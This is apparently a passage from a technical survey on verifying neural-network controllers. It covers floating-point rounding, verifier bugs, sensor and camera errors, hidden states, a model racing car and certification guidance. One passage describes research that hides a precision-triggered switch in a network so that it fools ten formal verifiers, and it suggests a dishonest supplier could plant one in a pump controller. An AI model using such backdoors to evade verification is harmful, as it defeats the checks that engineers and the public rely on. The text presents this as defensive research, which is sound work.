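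When a verifier checks the controller in advance and finds a counterexample, the engineer can retrain the network before anyone uses the plant. A run-time filter without a proof that an admissible input always exists may find none while the plant is moving, as happened in half of the nonlinear balancing-robot cases. The filter's sensors and computer also have to work correctly and on time at every update. Frequent corrections can take the plant to states that were rare in the network's training, where the network may propose poor inputs even if the filter keeps the plant safe.

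The two methods work well together. A prior check can show where a filter is needed, as it did for the emergency brake in the cruise-control study. If a network has passed the check everywhere in the invariant, a filter that enforces the same envelope should never intervene. If it does, the state has left the invariant, a sensor is wrong, or the computer isn't running the verified network.

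## Differences between the verified model and the running machine

If the water in the real tank leaves the proved interval, either one of the theorem's premises was false or the verifier had a bug and the theorem was never proved. A disturbance above W would make a premise false, but most of the proofs so far also assume that the computer evaluates the network exactly, that the controller reads the true state, and that the plant's equations leave out nothing important.

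### Rounding in the controller's computer

Most network verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but the machine runs it in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Rounding a number just below 1 changes it by less than 0.0000001, so a tank network with a margin of 0.1 cm could tolerate a million such errors.

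Rounding can still break a fact that a proof relies on. For the tank, checking the ends of an interval was enough because a higher level before the step always gives a higher level after it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding can break this kind of property in SoftSign, a common network unit. Its output, x/(1 + |x|), always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

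Large numbers that cancel are more dangerous. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 - 16,777,216 equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the shorter format can't represent 16,777,217. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such sums to hide a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another switch depended on the order in which the hardware added numbers. On one graphics card, that network was 98.11 per cent accurate when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11 per cent one at a time.

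Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on these networks, including three of β-CROWN. All ten missed the precision switch and the subtlest of the order switches. A dishonest supplier could build a precision switch into a pump controller, so that when the level is high, a 64-bit verifier computes full draining but the 32-bit controller leaves the pump off.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters for networks that nobody has sabotaged, using three image classifiers. A formally verified program had certified that no change to an image below a given size would alter the network's answer. A search found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the sizes people normally use.

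Murray then added a million to the output of every unit in one layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the next layer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a classifier of small colour photographs, with four million added, produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9 per cent of the total. Rounding is therefore a minor worry for an ordinary controller with a reasonable margin, but an engineer who receives a network from an untrusted source can't ignore it.

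### Treating rounding as a disturbance

If the engineer can bound the rounding error, the proof can include it in the disturbance, just as it can include the deviation of a network that imitates a hand-designed law. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE in this way. The network verifier must show that the network's output stays inside the control envelope even with an error of up to δ. The same method covers sensor and actuator errors.

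The envelope must also tolerate errors, and the cruise-control envelope from the original VerSAILLE study did not. It let the car come so close to the one ahead that only braking at exactly full power would prevent a crash. In the earlier braking example, braking at 4.99 m/s² instead of 5 increases the stopping distance from 40 m to 40.08 m. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope, proved the new one safe in KeYmaera X, and verified the network for acceleration errors of up to 1 in the model's units. This check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without these errors.

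A program called Daisy then generated *fixed-point* code, in which every number has a set number of binary digits after the point. Daisy uses enough digits to keep the total rounding error below δ. A larger δ can make the controller faster. For a simple robot that stays safe when its speed is off by up to 0.25, numbers of at most 17 bits were enough, and the code ran in 30 machine cycles instead of 68.

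If a network chooses between separate actions, such as braking, coasting and accelerating, a tiny error can change its choice near the boundary between two actions. The verifier then has to show that both actions are safe there. The cruise-control network with three actions passed this test for errors up to 0.01. The two collision-avoidance networks that had passed VerSAILLE's original check also passed this one, for errors up to a smaller limit.

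Bounding the rounding error is itself a research problem. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) notes that no generally applicable bound exists for quantised networks, which use fewer bits to save memory and time, so each kind of network needs its own analysis. Murray derives a bound for networks of ReLU and similar units. The resulting certifier takes milliseconds per image and rejected all the false certificates described above. The same problem arises with hand-designed controllers. In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues account for finite-precision arithmetic when they construct a controller automatically.

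An engineer could instead run a general software verifier on the network's C code, since such tools model the computer's arithmetic directly. So far they have performed poorly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs. On average, a verifier gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 per cent.

### Bugs in network verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and a bug in one can make it report a false statement as verified. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) count the answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer and 3,164 correct ones. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, and nnenum had 58. The software that checked the cruise-control networks relies on nnenum. Those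 58 answers are a reason to check the cruise-control proof with a second verifier, though they don't show that the proof is wrong.

The competition can also miss errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and detect a false "verified" only when another program finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. The networks are trained so that the quick searches most verifiers run first are unlikely to find these counterexamples.

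Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample earned full points even if it missed violating the property by up to 0.0001, because rounding might explain the difference. Such a near miss couldn't overrule another program's proof, though. So if an inductive step had a margin below 0.0001, programs answering "verified" and "falsified" could both have earned points.

A better remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, as Hellwig and colleagues did for reachability results with KeYmaera X. The verifier Marabou can produce such proofs for networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes its successor, the first checker for network proofs that has itself been proved correct. *TorchLean*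 (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check results from outside solvers, including Lyapunov and barrier inequalities.

Proof size limits this approach. A proof must cover every case the verifier split off, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network.

### Controllers that act on an estimate

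A sensor error affects the plant through the controller, so its effect depends on how strongly the controller reacts. For example, the tank network with two units leaves the pump off until the level error exceeds 9 cm, then removes the excess. If the sensor can be off by 0.25 cm, it may read 9.75 cm when the level error is 10 cm, and the network then removes only 0.75 cm. The worst next level error is 9.25 + W, so the interval [-10, 10] is invariant only for W up to 0.75 cm instead of 1 cm. To prove this, the engineer adds the sensor error to the query as another input.

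Cameras are harder to handle because the controller usually relies on a second network to estimate the state from each image. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the estimate as the true state plus an error within a fixed bound. For each state and time, the method computes V, the smallest distance to failure that the plant will reach under the worst errors and disturbances. It works backwards from the end of the time horizon on a grid of states, choosing at each point the error that lowers V fastest. If V is positive, the plant stays safe until the end of the horizon.

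The method can find the worst error exactly for a simple control law. For a neural network, it uses α,β-CROWN to compute the range of outputs over all estimates possible at a grid point, then assumes the worst output in that range.

In the first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a formula with two gains sets the turning rate. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator. They proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds if the errors stay within a bound that covers 99.68 per cent of the measured errors. When the bound covered 99.7 per cent, the proof failed and the calculation produced a path off the runway, but changing the gains made the aircraft safe again.

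Although the bound covers 99.68 per cent of image errors, it may not cover every error in a run. A camera taking 10 images per second takes 200 in 20 seconds. If their errors were independent, the chance that all of them stayed within the bound would be about 53 per cent. A larger error wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof wouldn't cover that run. Errors may also be larger on real images than on simulated ones.

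The second test is a simulated lunar rover that drives in the dark to save energy. The error in its position estimate grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. The method calculated how long the rover can safely drive before it needs light. This time was slightly shorter for a network than for the optimising controller it had learned to imitate, partly because the output ranges from α,β-CROWN were wider than necessary. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each grid state with the optimising controller, but these simulations missed many of the unsafe states.

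In a simplified rover problem, the region that the verification program NNV marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one the new method marked. The new method's guarantees cover only a fixed time, and because the method uses a grid, the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. The rover's four-dimensional grid had 100 million points.

### Effects missing from the plant's equations

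Every plant model omits some effects. The engineer can include an omitted effect in W if its size in one step has a bound that holds regardless of what happened in earlier steps. For example, if friction in the tank's pump changes the water level by at most 0.05 cm per step, adding 0.05 cm to W covers it.

A delay usually can't be handled this way. Suppose the pump's water takes one step to travel through a pipe, so that

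x' = x + u₋ + w,

where u₋ is the previous step's input. The water in the pipe is a *hidden state*, since two tanks with the same level can behave differently at the next step. Now take the law u = -x, which removes the whole error in one step according to the original model. With the delay, an empty pipe and no disturbance, an error of 1 cm goes through 1, 1, 0, -1, -1, 0 and back to 1 forever.

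Raising W doesn't help. If the error is at most c, two consecutive inputs can differ by up to 2c, so a proof that treats this difference as a disturbance has to allow for a next error of up to 2c + W. That is larger than c for every c, so the inductive step always fails.

The remedy is to add the missing quantity to the state, as with the slow pump earlier. Analyzing the pair (x, u₋) shows that u = -x is a bad choice but the original hand-designed law still works. With W = 0.6 and a start at zero, that law keeps the error within 2 cm, compared with 1.2 cm without the delay. Flexible parts need the same treatment, because a bending robot arm stores energy and releases it later, possibly in step with the controller's corrections. If no sensor measures the hidden state, the invariant must hold for every value that state could have.

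### A racing car in two hallways

The best hardware evidence comes from the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale model racing car. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov and colleagues trained networks to steer it around a corner in a hallway using *LiDAR*, which measures the distance to the walls with laser rays. They used the program Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds from any starting position in a 20 cm range. The proof succeeded for 7 of the 12 networks that used 21 rays. For one network with 41 rays, only 2 of the proof's 100 pieces were unfinished after 24 hours, and the other larger attempts failed.

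The team then drove the car ten times with each of the 12 networks in a real hallway with the same dimensions, and ten more times with each after covering most of the hallway's reflective surfaces. The table gives the number of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall.

| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

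With the surfaces covered, the verified networks crashed almost as often as the others, in 9 per cent of runs compared with 10 per cent. The theorem assumed that every ray returns the distance to the nearest wall, but when a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reports open space. The crashes therefore don't contradict the theorem. Even after the surfaces were covered, the team recorded a faulty scan of this kind that led to a crash.

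The difficulty of verifying a network was a better guide to how it performed in the hallway than whether verification succeeded. Verisig divides the starting range into pieces and needs smaller ones when a network's output changes sharply with its inputs. In the unmodified hallway, the five networks verified with 0.5 cm pieces avoided the walls in 45 of 50 runs, while the two that needed 0.2 cm pieces did so in 2 of 20. The two groups were also trained with different algorithms, so piece size may not be the cause of the difference.

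One possible remedy is to include missing rays in the model. When the team removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the networks crashed much as they had in the hallway, but the team couldn't train a network that withstood such faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reuses the same recordings and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

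Another follow-up, *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021), removed the 7-second limit. They divide a track into five kinds of segment and train a network for each. They prove that the car crosses each segment safely and always leaves it in a state from which it can safely enter any other kind. By induction, the car is safe on any track built from these segments. They tested this on a simulated car, so the work provides no new evidence about reflections.

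In a more recent hardware test, Detailleur and colleagues used a balancing robot, which they modeled with wheels that never slip and gears that have no *backlash*, the small gap that gear teeth must cross when a motor reverses. The real gears do have backlash, which is a hidden state. While the teeth cross the gap, the motor's torque doesn't reach the wheels, so W would have to be as large as the torque. The robot still balanced, so the network tolerated this amount of backlash in those runs, but the proof doesn't cover it.

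### What certification guidance asks for

DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some tests. The applicant must justify that the method is sound, and must describe and justify every assumption, including those about the computer that will run the software. Some tests on that computer are still required.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2) requires the applicant to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to assess how converting the trained model for its final hardware affects its behaviour. The paper lists formal methods as one possible source of evidence but doesn't require an inductive invariant. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) calls for a structured safety argument supported by evidence, which can include a proof.

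The DO-333 rule would have required a team seeking approval for the racing car to justify the assumption that every LiDAR ray returns the distance to a wall. A single drive past a reflective surface could have shown that this assumption was false.
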